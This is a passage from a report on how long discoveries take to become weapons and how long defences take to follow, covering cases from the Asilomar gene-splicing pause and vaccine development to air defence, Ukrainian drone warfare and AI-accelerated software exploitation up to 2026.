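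NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates in a new round of talks on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) made progress in August on a body to review new science. This work is more urgent because AI systems might help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The delegates remained divided over how far states may restrict exports of biological materials and technology, and they had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a review conference in 2027.

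### Gene splicing and the Asilomar meeting

In November 1973 the biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, with their colleagues, reported that they could join pieces of DNA and have bacteria copy the result. Some scientists were already worried that such experiments might accidentally create a dangerous germ. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

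About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to end the pause for most experiments and to match precautions to the estimated risk, with more secure laboratories for riskier work. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on these principles on 23 June 1976, two years and seven months after Cohen and Boyer's paper. The agency began to relax the rules a few years later, as evidence accumulated that the risks were lower than first feared.

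People who think controls can come before a weapon often cite this case. The scientists acted while the danger was still hypothetical, though no law required them to. Competitors in several countries gave up experiments that might have made them famous. The restraint did little lasting harm to the field, which produced human insulin for patients by 1982.

Hardly anyone had a strong reason to reject the pause, which lasted only seven months. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of the American ones depended on the same agency for money. Companies had not yet invested much, and scientists who feared that Congress would impose stricter rules had a reason to write their own. In 1939, Szilard asked an equally small group of physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions, but one French team refused and the agreement collapsed.

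Asilomar also dealt with accidents, and its organisers left weapons off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention is the relevant control for weapons made by gene splicing. It covers germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applied to gene splicing from the day it took effect, 16 months after Cohen and Boyer's paper. Governments had agreed on that wording before the experiments took place. In law, this is one of the clearest cases of a control that came before the weapon.

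It did not stop the Soviet Union, the one government known to have wanted the weapon badly. Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders that the new biology could produce better weapons, which was a main reason the state created Biopreparat. While Western biologists were limiting their experiments for safety, and a few Soviet colleagues were attending the Asilomar meeting, the Soviet state was recruiting researchers to use the same discovery in secret.

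The reply is mostly right about Asilomar, but it overstates the point if it means that governments only give up things nobody wants. Nixon closed the American army's biological programme even though it was large and had 26 years of work behind it. He could do so because a stronger weapon was available and because the decision did not depend on trusting the Soviet Union.

### How long a vaccine takes

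Some medical defences are older than the weapons. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, and Louis Pasteur publicly tested an anthrax vaccine in sheep in 1881, 34 years before the German sabotage campaign. The undefended period for anthrax would therefore be negative only for vaccinated animals, which generally did not include army horses.

A defence can also lapse. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination around 1980, after doctors had eradicated the disease, so most people born since then have no protection. Two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still hold the virus. When American officials began to worry about an attack, they had to order new vaccine. Grunden and Tuovinen recount that a French company found 85 million usable doses it had kept frozen for about 40 years.

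Vaccines for new diseases used to take years or decades to develop. Scientists identified the polio virus in 1908 and had a vaccine in 1955. They identified the Ebola virus in 1976, and regulators first approved a vaccine in 2019. HIV, identified in 1983, still has no vaccine. The fastest vaccine before Covid-19 took four years, according to *The need for speed* by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccines against epidemics.

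Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The table breaks down the time from then until a leading Western regulator first authorised the two fastest vaccines, using dates from CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022).

| Stage | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Design, first doses and animal tests, up to the first injection of a volunteer | 103 days | 65 days |
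| Early human trials | 95 days | 133 days |
| Large trial and regulatory review | 128 days | 144 days |
| Total | 326 days | 342 days |

Design was the shortest step in developing the Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on its vaccine design within two days of the viral genome's publication, so faster design could have saved at most two days. It had made a first batch by day 42. Human trials and review took 68% of the total development time for Pfizer-BioNTech and 81% for Moderna.

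The two days of design depended on years of earlier work. Researchers had studied two related viruses, SARS and MERS, and knew which part of the virus to target. In 2016 the American government had promised Moderna up to $125 million for a vaccine against the Zika virus using the same technology. Counting from the genome therefore measures how fast companies could adapt an existing method, and a vaccine against an unfamiliar kind of germ would probably take longer.

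Trials are slow because researchers have to wait for people to fall ill. In the large trial, half the volunteers get the vaccine and half get a placebo. If the groups are the same size, the vaccine's efficacy is

1 − (cases in the vaccinated group / cases in the placebo group)

Pfizer-BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine trial had 8 cases in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group, which gives an efficacy of 95%. The time a trial needs to collect enough cases depends on how common the disease is. If 0.4% of people catch it each month, a placebo group of 20,000 will produce 160 cases in two months. At a tenth of that rate, it would take 20 months. The pandemic's rapid spread therefore helped to show sooner that the vaccines worked.

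Companies also saved time by overlapping the steps. Pfizer-BioNTech tested several versions at once, combined two stages of trials and had enrolled 30,000 people by day 54 of the combined trial. CEPI estimates that the large trials took about four months, compared with 26 to 48 for typical vaccines, and that the review took less than a month instead of twelve. The time spent waiting for meetings and approvals between steps fell from about a year to under three weeks. Much of the old delay was therefore not scientific, and money and urgency could remove it.

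Manufacturing hardly appears in the table because companies started production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. AstraZeneca began commercial production in early summer 2020, months before its vaccine was authorised on 30 December. Governments paid for much of this early production, accepting that they might have to throw the doses away. Groves had taken the same kind of risk when he paid for several ways of making bomb material.

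Many people waited long after authorisation for a vaccine. By the end of October 2021, nearly 22 months after the genome was published, about half the world's people had received a first dose, but in the poorest countries fewer than 5% had. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and CEPI also blames export bans and a shortage of early money at COVAX, the programme meant to share vaccines fairly. By this report's measure, the countermeasure lag for Covid-19 was about a year for the first people vaccinated and more than two years for many others.

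### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 the G7 and G20 governments endorsed a goal of having a vaccine ready for first use and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic germ. CEPI's *What will it take?* reports that the world had recorded just over 2 million Covid-19 cases in April 2020, 100 days after the virus's genome was published, and almost 70 million when the first vaccine arrived. The comparison overstates the benefit of a 100-day vaccine, since factories would still have needed months to make enough doses, but an early vaccine for doctors and the elderly would have saved many lives.

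CEPI estimates that developing a vaccine with the best methods of 2020 combined would still take 250 to 300 days. To cut that to 100 days, it proposes doing much of the work before an outbreak by testing prototype vaccines against each major family of viruses. Once a new virus appeared, developers would spend about five weeks adapting a prototype, eight weeks testing it in people and one week on approval. Eight weeks is too short to judge the vaccine by counting infections, so regulators would rely on the immune response it produced and authorise it first for the people at highest risk.

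That is the plan's main gamble. China and Russia authorised vaccines in July and August 2020 without results from a large efficacy trial, about four months before Britain authorised Pfizer-BioNTech's. Under CEPI's plan, regulators would at least have earlier data on a similar vaccine. But a vaccine can trigger an immune response without protecting people, and a rare side effect might not show up until thousands of people had been vaccinated.

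In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) called the target "not yet achievable in many areas". The United States and several European governments had cut their funding, and research on drugs had suffered most.

The test came four months later, on 15 May, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus. Scientists had identified it in Uganda in 2007, but earlier outbreaks were small and there was no approved vaccine. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that CEPI signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks of the international emergency declaration. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of an Oxford University vaccine for its first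 trials. Volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014.

No vaccine had been approved by day 100. The next steps depended on money, regulators and health workers who could trace patients' contacts, and CEPI was $128 million short. A trial in the Congo began in October with a vaccine licensed for the related Ebola virus, and added the Oxford vaccine on 30 November (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). By then the country had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths (Xinhua, *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo*, 2026).

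The Oxford vaccine entered its efficacy trial 199 days after the outbreak was declared. Pfizer-BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine had reached the same stage 198 days after the virus's genome was published. The intervals start from different events, and the Congo trial had far less money and a much harder setting, but six years of preparation had not made this step any faster. The Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses, so supply was not the obstacle. The epidemic was killing about half its confirmed patients, and regulators could have released the doses based on the immune response, as the 100-day plan envisages. But nobody yet knew whether the vaccine worked, and giving it to everyone at risk would have made that harder to find out.

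## Measurements across many weapons, 1964 to 2026

The delays in the individual episodes range from days to more than a century. In the 1960s, US government agencies paid for three studies that examined many inventions to find typical delays. The army's study estimated that armies took about 20 years to learn to use a new weapon well. The other two traced inventions back to the research behind them, but gave different estimates of how much of it was basic science. There is less evidence on countermeasures, and most of it comes from individual cases.

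### Eighteen weapons from the pike to the atomic bomb

The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964) covered 18 major advances, from the long Macedonian pike of about 359 BC to the atomic bomb. Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, led the work. His team of historians and former officers produced 58 papers in about five months and warned that the result was not definitive.

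Dupuy's team divided a weapon's early life into three steps: invention, when someone builds a workable prototype; adoption, when an army acquires the weapon; and assimilation, when the army's tactics and organisation make full use of it. An army can own a weapon for decades without fighting well with it. The first reliable handguns, for example, left their users defenceless during the slow reloading, and armies took about 50 years to arrange the men in ranks that fired in turn.

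The team estimated that weapons took about 20 years, or one generation, to go from adoption to assimilation when three conditions were met: capable leaders, coordination of a country's science and industry, and a chance to learn from combat. Without them it took longer. This delay had hardly changed in a century, although inventors were turning ideas into prototypes faster. The table uses the study's dates but counts from each weapon's first appearance, because the adoption dates are less clear.

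| Weapon | First appearance | Full assimilation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder weapons | Cannon, by 1326 | Flintlock musket with bayonet, about 1700 | about 375 |
| Machine gun and high-explosive shell | 1883 to the mid-1890s | German combat teams, 1918 | about 23 to 35 |
| Tank | 1916 | German armoured divisions, 1939 to 1940 | 23 to 24 |
| Fighter-bomber | 1917 | German air support for tanks, 1939 to 1940 | 22 to 23 |
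| Atomic bomb as a battlefield weapon | 1945 | Not by 1964 | more than 19 |

The figure of 20 years may partly reflect the gap between wars. The team judged assimilation by signs such as confident use in attack and a sharp fall in the user's casualties, which appear only in war. Germany may have worked out how to use tanks years before 1939, but it had no major war to prove it. The world wars began 25 years apart, so a weapon invented in the first and judged in the second will have a lag of about 20 years, no matter how quickly the army learned to use it.

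The estimate for the earlier step, from invention to adoption, is weaker. The study's summary gives 15 to 20 years, but its conclusions use the same figure for how long after a major war new weapons tend to appear. Even as a postwar interval, the figure fits poorly, because the first group of modern rifles and guns appeared in the 1840s, at least 25 years after the Napoleonic Wars. Adoption sometimes took much longer than 20 years. A British major invented a serviceable breech-loading rifle in 1776, but muzzle-loaders remained standard in most armies until the 1860s.

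Dupuy later blamed military leaders for most of the delay. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018) quotes his view that fitting a weapon into tactics had mattered more than inventing it. The 1964 study also attributed the delay to tight budgets and large stocks of old weapons after each war. These explanations are hard to separate, because a general who prefers the old rifle and a treasury that has already paid for it will both choose to keep it.

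Armies can also learn to survive a new weapon by changing their tactics. In the American Civil War, 21.3 of every 1,000 US soldiers were killed in action per year. The rate fell to 12.0 in the First World War, even though weapons were far deadlier. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization attributes the difference largely to dispersion, the practice of spreading soldiers out so that each shell or burst of fire hits fewer of them. Dispersion needed no invention, but armies often adopted it only after heavy losses.

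### Project Hindsight

The US Defense Department ran Project Hindsight to find out whether its research money produced better weapons. The study published early results in 1966 and 1967, and the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering published the final report, *Project Hindsight*, in 1969. Teams of scientists and engineers examined the designs of 20 recent systems, including nuclear missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They looked for anything that an older system with the same job had lacked, then used interviews and files to find out who had first had the idea and shown that it could work.

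The teams counted each such step as one "event" and documented 710. They classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to go from conception to use in a weapon. Some basic research done purely to expand knowledge took 20 years or more.

*Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's 1967 summary in the journal *Science*, compared the new systems with ones 10 to 20 years older. Only 10% of the innovations in the new systems existed when engineers designed the old ones. Most of the improvement came from combining many small advances. Improving a howitzer took five to seven advances, while going from the first Minuteman nuclear missile to the second took about 50.

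Much of this research happened after governments had committed to building the weapon. About 41% of the research events behind the Lance missile and 60% of those behind the Minuteman II occurred after development began. Officials had approved Lance after engineers assured them that the necessary knowledge already existed. The engineers who gave such assurances had extrapolated from experience and were too optimistic. Builders keep running into problems that need new research, so a clean sequence of discovery, recognition and construction is a simplification.

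Development itself was often quick. The C-141 transport aircraft entered service three and a half years after its contract, and the navigation satellite took about six years from serious proposal to regular operation. The Polaris submarine missile was ready in 1960, only about three years after engineers settled the main technical questions. It used surprisingly little new technology, probably because its schedule left no time for slow research. Its launching system, for instance, drew mainly on torpedo technology from before 1945.

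### TRACES and the choice of look-back period

Project Hindsight alarmed people who depended on government money for basic research. Sherwin and Isenson reported that only 0.3% of the 710 events, or about two, came from science with no practical aim. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a rival study, TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science), published in 1968.

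TRACES followed five inventions back to their origins, in some cases to research from the 1850s: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, a magnetic material used in computer memory, and a technique for trapping molecules in frozen gas. About 70% of the important steps were research with no practical mission, and such research was most common 20 to 30 years before the invention. The average time from conceiving an invention to demonstrating it was nine years.

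The two studies therefore found a similar delay once someone had a practical goal. Their findings about earlier research differed, largely because they covered different lengths of time. Hindsight generally went back only to 1945 for technology and 1935 for science. If the research behind a weapon is spread evenly over the 50 years before it, a study that covers only the last 20 of those years will find 40% of the research, and the average age of what it finds will be 10 years instead of 25.

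Hindsight's shorter search period still had some justification. In most of its systems, events became scarcer beyond about five years before development began, so searching slightly further back might have found few more. But this pattern is partly a result of the method, because the teams counted only what was new since the previous system and left out older science used in both, however important it was. For example, the engineers had learned the laws of Newton and Maxwell during their education, and these laws never appeared as events.

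The samples also differed. TRACES studied five successful inventions, too few to give a typical delay, and none was a weapon. Hindsight also studied only successes, and it weighted every event equally, so the transistor counted for no more than a better way of welding aluminium. Hindsight defended this by arguing that a transistor is of little use in a missile whose other parts are too large and heavy. That is true of building one missile, but the transistor made many more things possible than the weld did.

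Both studies can be right about the interval they measured. Nine years is a reasonable estimate for research that already has a goal, and 20 to 30 years is a better one for research whose use nobody has yet seen. Sherwin and Isenson did not question the value of pure science over 50 years or more. Between 2004 and 2006, the army used the method again to study a tank, a helicopter and two missiles (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007, *Enhancing Army Science and Technology*). The study set out to learn why those four projects had succeeded, so its sample has the same bias towards successes.

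### From papers to patents

Researchers can now trace such links by computer. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones connected 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles, using the references in both. About 61% of the patents led back to at least one article, directly or through other patents. This method covers far more inventions than Hindsight's interviews could, including many that nobody ever used.

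The time from a paper to a patent is easy to calculate but a poor measure of how long a discovery took to become a weapon. Hülsmeyer patented his ship detector 18 years after Hertz's experiments, but Britain did not have a working radar network for another 35 years. For nuclear energy, the time from paper to patent is negative, because Szilard applied for his chain-reaction patent before anyone had discovered fission.

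References also miss some links between science and weapons, because governments can keep military patents secret, as Britain did with Szilard's, and an engineer who learned a theory from a textbook may not cite a source. A patent is also weak evidence of when a factory could make the device. These records are better for comparing how close different fields are to practical use than for predicting when a discovery will become a weapon.

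### Air defence since 1944

Defenders usually start late because they learn about a weapon late. According to a CIA analysis of weapons research, foreign intelligence may not observe a long-range missile until its flight tests, three to five years after its designers began work.

Norsk Luftvern's *The Offence Sets the Agenda* argues that air defences have generally arrived five to ten years after an attacker showed they were needed. It is an unsigned, AI-assisted article with hardly any sources, so its general rule is weak evidence, but its cases are useful. It dates the threat of nuclear-armed bombers to about 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The American Nike Ajax surface-to-air missile followed in 1953 and the Soviet SA-2 in 1957. Those gaps are four and eight years, though the article gives the range as five to eight.

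The four years for Nike Ajax understate its development time, which was about eight years. The US Army started the project in 1945 because jet bombers were already beginning to fly too fast and too high for anti-aircraft guns. The Americans had done half the work before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

Britain developed an effective defence much more quickly against the German V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft filled with explosives. The first V-1s hit England on 13 June 1944. In mid-July the British moved their anti-aircraft guns to the coast, where they had a clear field of fire. On 28 August, 76 days after the attacks began, the defences stopped 90 of the 94 bombs that approached.

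Most of the equipment already existed. The guns had new radars and aiming computers, and their shells carried proximity fuzes, tiny radio devices that set off each shell near its target. Earlier shells exploded after a set time, which gunners had to estimate. Work on the fuze had begun in 1940, and British intelligence had identified the V-1 in 1943. The V-1 also flew straight and at a steady speed, so a computer could predict its path. Arranging and supplying the defence took 76 days, but engineers had spent years preparing it.

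The V-2, a ballistic missile, first struck London on 8 September 1944. Britain had prepared, and had the same scientists and the same reason to hurry as in June, but the V-2 was much harder to defend against because it fell faster than sound. No gun or aircraft could stop it. The attacks ended in March 1945 because Allied armies overran the launching areas.

Short-range ballistic missiles remained hard to stop for decades. When Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, the United States used a version of the Patriot air-defence missile that had been adapted at short notice. How many Scuds it hit is still disputed. A version designed to destroy missiles by direct collision arrived about ten years later. The Scud had already been in service for three decades by 1991, so by this report's definitions the undefended period was closer to 40 years than to ten. Norsk Luftvern starts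 counting only after a weapon has exposed a weakness in the defence, which makes the defence look faster.

### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced some fast countermeasures. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Russian jamming had cut the hit rate of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, from about 70% to 6% in six weeks. Russia already had jammers at the front, so its troops mainly had to adjust them to block or imitate the satellite signals.

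Jamming also worked against many small drones, which need a radio link to their pilots. In 2024 Russian units began using drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them. The fibre carries no radio signal to jam, although it limits the drone's range and can snag or break. By spring 2025, a year or so after the new drones appeared, both armies were hanging nets over supply roads to catch drones. Nets are cheap and quick to put up, but they are a partial defence because they protect only the places they cover.

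Russia began using the Shahed, a cheap long-range attack drone designed in Iran, against Ukraine in September 2022. Within months, Ukraine had teams hunting the drones with machine guns mounted on trucks. The guns were a poor defence against large attacks, and expensive air-defence missiles were too scarce to use on every drone. By summer 2025, almost three years after the first attacks, Ukraine was also using small interceptor drones.

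Western manufacturers were slower. Norsk Luftvern reports that several presented low-cost interceptors at the Farnborough air show in July 2026, nearly four years after Russia's first Shahed attacks. Most were still concepts, without firm prices. It attributes the delay to ministries waiting for combat to prove a threat, then for a budget, and then for engineers to develop the weapon. As of June 2026, Norway, which borders Russia, planned to decide in spring 2028 on buying long-range air defences.

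Being under attack gave Ukraine an advantage, because its need was immediate and its equipment was tested daily. It also accepted simpler equipment than a peacetime ministry would probably buy. The comparison is not entirely fair to the manufacturers, since some of their interceptors are meant to stop a wider range of threats.

### Whether the delays have shortened

The dates of the world wars explain much of the apparent decline in the time from discovery to weapon. Phosgene took about 103 years, germs 39, radar 53, tabun about ten and the atomic bomb less than seven, but all five became weapons between 1915 and 1945, when the wars created a demand for new ones. Any discovery from 1812 that first became a weapon in that period must have taken at least 103 years or so, and any from 1938 at most about seven. The nerve agent VX, developed mostly in peacetime, took about ten years, roughly as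 long as tabun.

The research stage probably did get somewhat shorter. Dupuy's team found 108 years between the first flight of a tiny model aircraft and the Wrights' aeroplane, but only 14 between the Wrights' aeroplane and the fighter-bomber. These intervals cover different kinds of work, so they do not show how much development sped up. But laboratories, professional engineers and better manufacturing plausibly made it quicker to turn an idea into a prototype. The same study found no similar improvement in how quickly armies learned to use the weapons they had bought.

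The time it took to defend against these weapons shows no clear trend. In the table, this time starts at the first large-scale use of each weapon, because several of the defenders learned about the weapon only then.

| Weapon | Countermeasure | Delay | What the defender already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine, 1915 | Hypo Helmet | 45 days | Known neutralising chemicals and a captured German helmet |
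| Foil strips against German radar, 1943 | Attachments that separated foil from aircraft | about 5 months | Working radars and skilled engineers |
| V-1, 1944 | Coastal guns with radar and proximity fuzes | 76 days | All the main parts |
| Scud, 1991 | Redesigned Patriot | about 10 years | A missile built to hit aircraft |
| Shahed drones, 2022 | Interceptor drones | almost 3 years | Cheap drone parts and experienced pilots |
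| Excalibur shells in Ukraine | Russian jamming | about 6 weeks | Jammers at the front |

Defenders responded to chlorine in 1915 about as fast as they responded to Excalibur more than a century later, and in both cases they could adapt something that already existed. The slowest defence in the table needed a missile redesigned to collide with another missile in flight, and its designers worked mostly in peacetime. War and preparation explain the fast responses better than the date does, though the V-2 shows that even with both, defenders cannot stop some weapons.

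Six cases are too few to show how much each factor contributes, and the list leaves out weapons that still have no good defence. The defences also differ in quality, since the list counts both a hood that leaks and a missile that usually hits. There is no overall trend, though software may be an exception, because a defender can copy a patch to millions of machines without building anything.

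## Software flaws, attacks and patches, 1972 to 2026

Software is the only field where analysts measure both attacks and repairs every year, and where attackers and defenders both already use AI. Attackers now often exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure, and sometimes before a patch exists. Organisations typically take about three months to install the patch.

### Memory errors and the Morris worm

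Some software defences have been slow. In 1972 the computer security consultant James Anderson described a programming error in a study for the US Air Force. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data but does not check the data's length. Any data that does not fit overwrites the neighbouring memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the computer.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers on the internet. It used several weaknesses, including this kind of memory error. Morris apparently did not mean to damage anything, but the worm copied itself far more often than he intended and overloaded the machines. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, though this began as a rough guess.

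Programmers at Berkeley and other universities posted the first fixes within about a day. Some administrators received them late because they had disconnected their computers to keep the worm out.

Those fixes closed only the flaws that the worm had used, and many other programs contained the same kind of error. A decade later, in 1998, Crispin Cowan and colleagues presented a general protection called StackGuard, which placed a check value in memory so that a program could detect the overwriting and stop. Microsoft included similar protections in a free update for Windows XP in August 2004.

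The weapon lag was therefore 16 years, probably because few computers in the 1970s were open to strangers. If the Windows update counts as general issue, the countermeasure lag was 32 years and the undefended period was 16 years. The protections made attacks harder but not impossible. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) lists a related memory error among the serious Windows flaws that its AI system found that year, 54 years after Anderson's study.

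### An average of minus seven days

Time to exploit is the number of days from the release of a patch for a flaw to the first known attack using the flaw. It is negative when the attack comes first. The best-known figures come from Google's Mandiant division, which investigates break-ins. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average as 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025.

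A negative average means that attacks began, on average, before the patch came out. Security researchers call such an attack a zero-day, because the defenders have had no days to prepare. But the average mixes zero-days with attacks on flaws that already had a patch, and a few extreme cases can dominate it. Suppose attackers use nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The average is

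(9 × 10 − 160) / 10 = −7 days

although the patch came first in nine cases out of ten. A median would be more informative.

Other evidence suggests that zero-days really have become common. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that attackers are "routinely" exploiting flaws before a patch is available, and the three flaws Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days. Patches for them still mattered, because more groups may attack after a patch comes out. At least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before it was patched in late July 2025, and three more joined afterwards.

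The series also covers only flaws with a known attack, which are a tiny minority. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added just over 110 flaws to its list of those that attackers have exploited between November 2025 and May 2026. Software makers and researchers published nearly 40,000 flaws in the first half of 2026, so roughly 0.3% reached the list. The true share is higher because some attacks go unnoticed, but most flaws probably never lead to an attack.

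The most recent figures are the least certain. The average for 2025 will rise if attackers first use a 2025 flaw in 2027, and fall if investigators discover that an attack began earlier than they thought.

AI explains little of the drop up to 2025. Mandiant does not regard AI as the direct cause of breaches in 2025, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and organisational failures. Criminals also became faster by organising better. In 2022, a group that broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand access to a partner, such as a ransomware gang. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, because the first group was often installing the partner's tools as it broke in.

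### Under 24 hours to attack, 87 days to repair

Microsoft's report on digital defence (2026) puts the median time from "discovery in the wild to weaponisation" at less than 24 hours. A company executive repeated the claim to the UN Security Council on 24 November, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft executive says AI is shortening response time to attacks* (2026).

The Microsoft figure resembles a weapon lag because it seems to run until someone has a working attack, rather than until someone uses it. Its starting point is less clear, because researchers often say they have found a flaw "in the wild" when attackers are already using it, and in that case the weapon came before the discovery. The same report says the time from disclosure to exploitation has fallen to single-digit days, so the 24-hour figure does not mean that attackers usually reach their victims within a day.

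The table compares the main measurements.

| Measured by | Start | End | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch released | First known attack | Average of −7 days in 2025 (estimated) |
| Microsoft | Flaw discovered "in the wild" | Flaw weaponised | Median under 24 hours |
| Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard | Flaw disclosed | First confirmed attack | Average of one day in 2026 |
| Moody's, a credit rating agency | Flaw disclosed | Flaw repaired, if attackers have used it | Median of 87 days |
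| Moody's | Flaw disclosed | Flaw repaired, if no attack is known | Median of 107 days |

The dashboard's average was a week in 2025, when Mandiant's was already negative. The two averages use different starting points and probably different sets of flaws, so each series is comparable only with itself. The dashboard also shows a forecast average of one minute for 2027. It seems to extend a steep trend line and is weak evidence of how long real attackers would need to choose and reach their targets.

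The repair times come from *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Organisations repaired flaws under attack only 20 days sooner than other flaws. Microsoft estimates a shorter time, 30 to 60 days, for critical flaws in internet-facing systems, according to *Microsoft Reveals How Quickly AI Is Weaponising Vulnerabilities* (DIGIT, 2026). Both figures could be right if organisations repair their most exposed systems first. Moody's published its report in October 2026 but used data from February, and it warns that both attack and repair times may have changed since.

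### From a patch or a rumour to an attack

A patch helps attackers as well as defenders because it shows which part of a program changed, and so roughly where the old version was weak. Microsoft's security testers say that "a patch is also a disclosure". Working out an attack from a patch used to take a skilled person days or weeks, but AI can now do much of the work in hours. Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on patches than to search for unknown flaws with it.

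In late August 2026 attackers combined two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing office printers. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers used AI models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure another group of attackers, probably also using AI, began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that in one case the attackers gained control of a whole network within minutes.

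In November, Google reported that its researchers had found a criminal system that monitored new patches for popular web software, wrote exploits and ran them without human involvement. The system's server also held data stolen from victims. In September, Google had said that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind used against real targets.

Attackers may not even need a patch to find a flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found that his AI agents could locate a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. In a passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), he writes that he could have been exploiting it well before the public patch.

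This threatens the way open-source projects handle flaws. Maintainers usually keep a flaw secret among a small group while they prepare the fix, but they often work in public, where outsiders can infer a flaw from an unusual change or a hint in a discussion. Soviet physicists drew a similar inference when well-known American names disappeared from the journals.

*Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) says the first reported attempts to exploit a flaw called PHP2Shell came 19 minutes after its disclosure in October 2026. But Amazon said it had detected an attempt four days before disclosure. The case therefore counts as either a very fast response to an announcement or a zero-day, depending on which attempt is counted as the first. If the earlier attempt was real, disclosure did not start the attacks, though it probably brought in many more attackers.

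These cases show what AI can do, but not how often attackers use it. Microsoft says the volume of AI-directed attacks is still low and that people direct most complex intrusions in important ways. AI-built attacks can also fail. In May Google confirmed the first case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that mistakes in setting it up probably hindered the attack.

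Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Coker's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026) reports that, in Microsoft's data, attacks through applications open to the internet rose from 15% of incidents in 2025 to 24% in 2026. AI probably contributed to that increase, but attackers were already relying more on software flaws before AI became important.

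### AI that finds flaws first

Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws before attackers do. Microsoft's AI system found flaws in Windows, including several that could have let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. The flaws were in parts of Windows that take people a lot of work to check, and Microsoft says it found each one before anyone exploited it.

The number of fixes has risen quickly. Microsoft releases most of its patches once a month, and CrowdStrike's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) counts 164 fixes in April and 130 in May. By November, Infosecurity Magazine was reporting 1,235 in a single month. If the two counts are comparable, that is more than nine times as many as in May. Most of these flaws probably already existed, so the increase does not mean that Windows became less safe.

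Finding flaws faster creates far more work. Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* says the number of flaws published worldwide is on course to roughly double in 2026. Each fix also gives attackers a clue about the flaw it repairs, so faster discovery can raise the risk for customers who install patches slowly. Microsoft expects the number of known but unpatched flaws to rise sharply for several years before it falls.

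The hope that it will eventually fall rests on an advantage defenders have. A software maker can search its own source code for flaws before release, and one fix can protect every customer who installs it. An attacker who finds the same flaw can use it against fewer targets as the patch spreads. But programmers keep writing new code, and many old devices no longer receive patches.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and asks how AI might change each. For example, defenders can design and monitor their networks, while attackers can choose when to strike and need to succeed only once. Lohn concludes that no single answer applies to the whole field, and calls the individual assessments preliminary. The argument that defenders benefit because attacks take time already looks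 weaker in 2026.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier ones. To give defenders a head start, it withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

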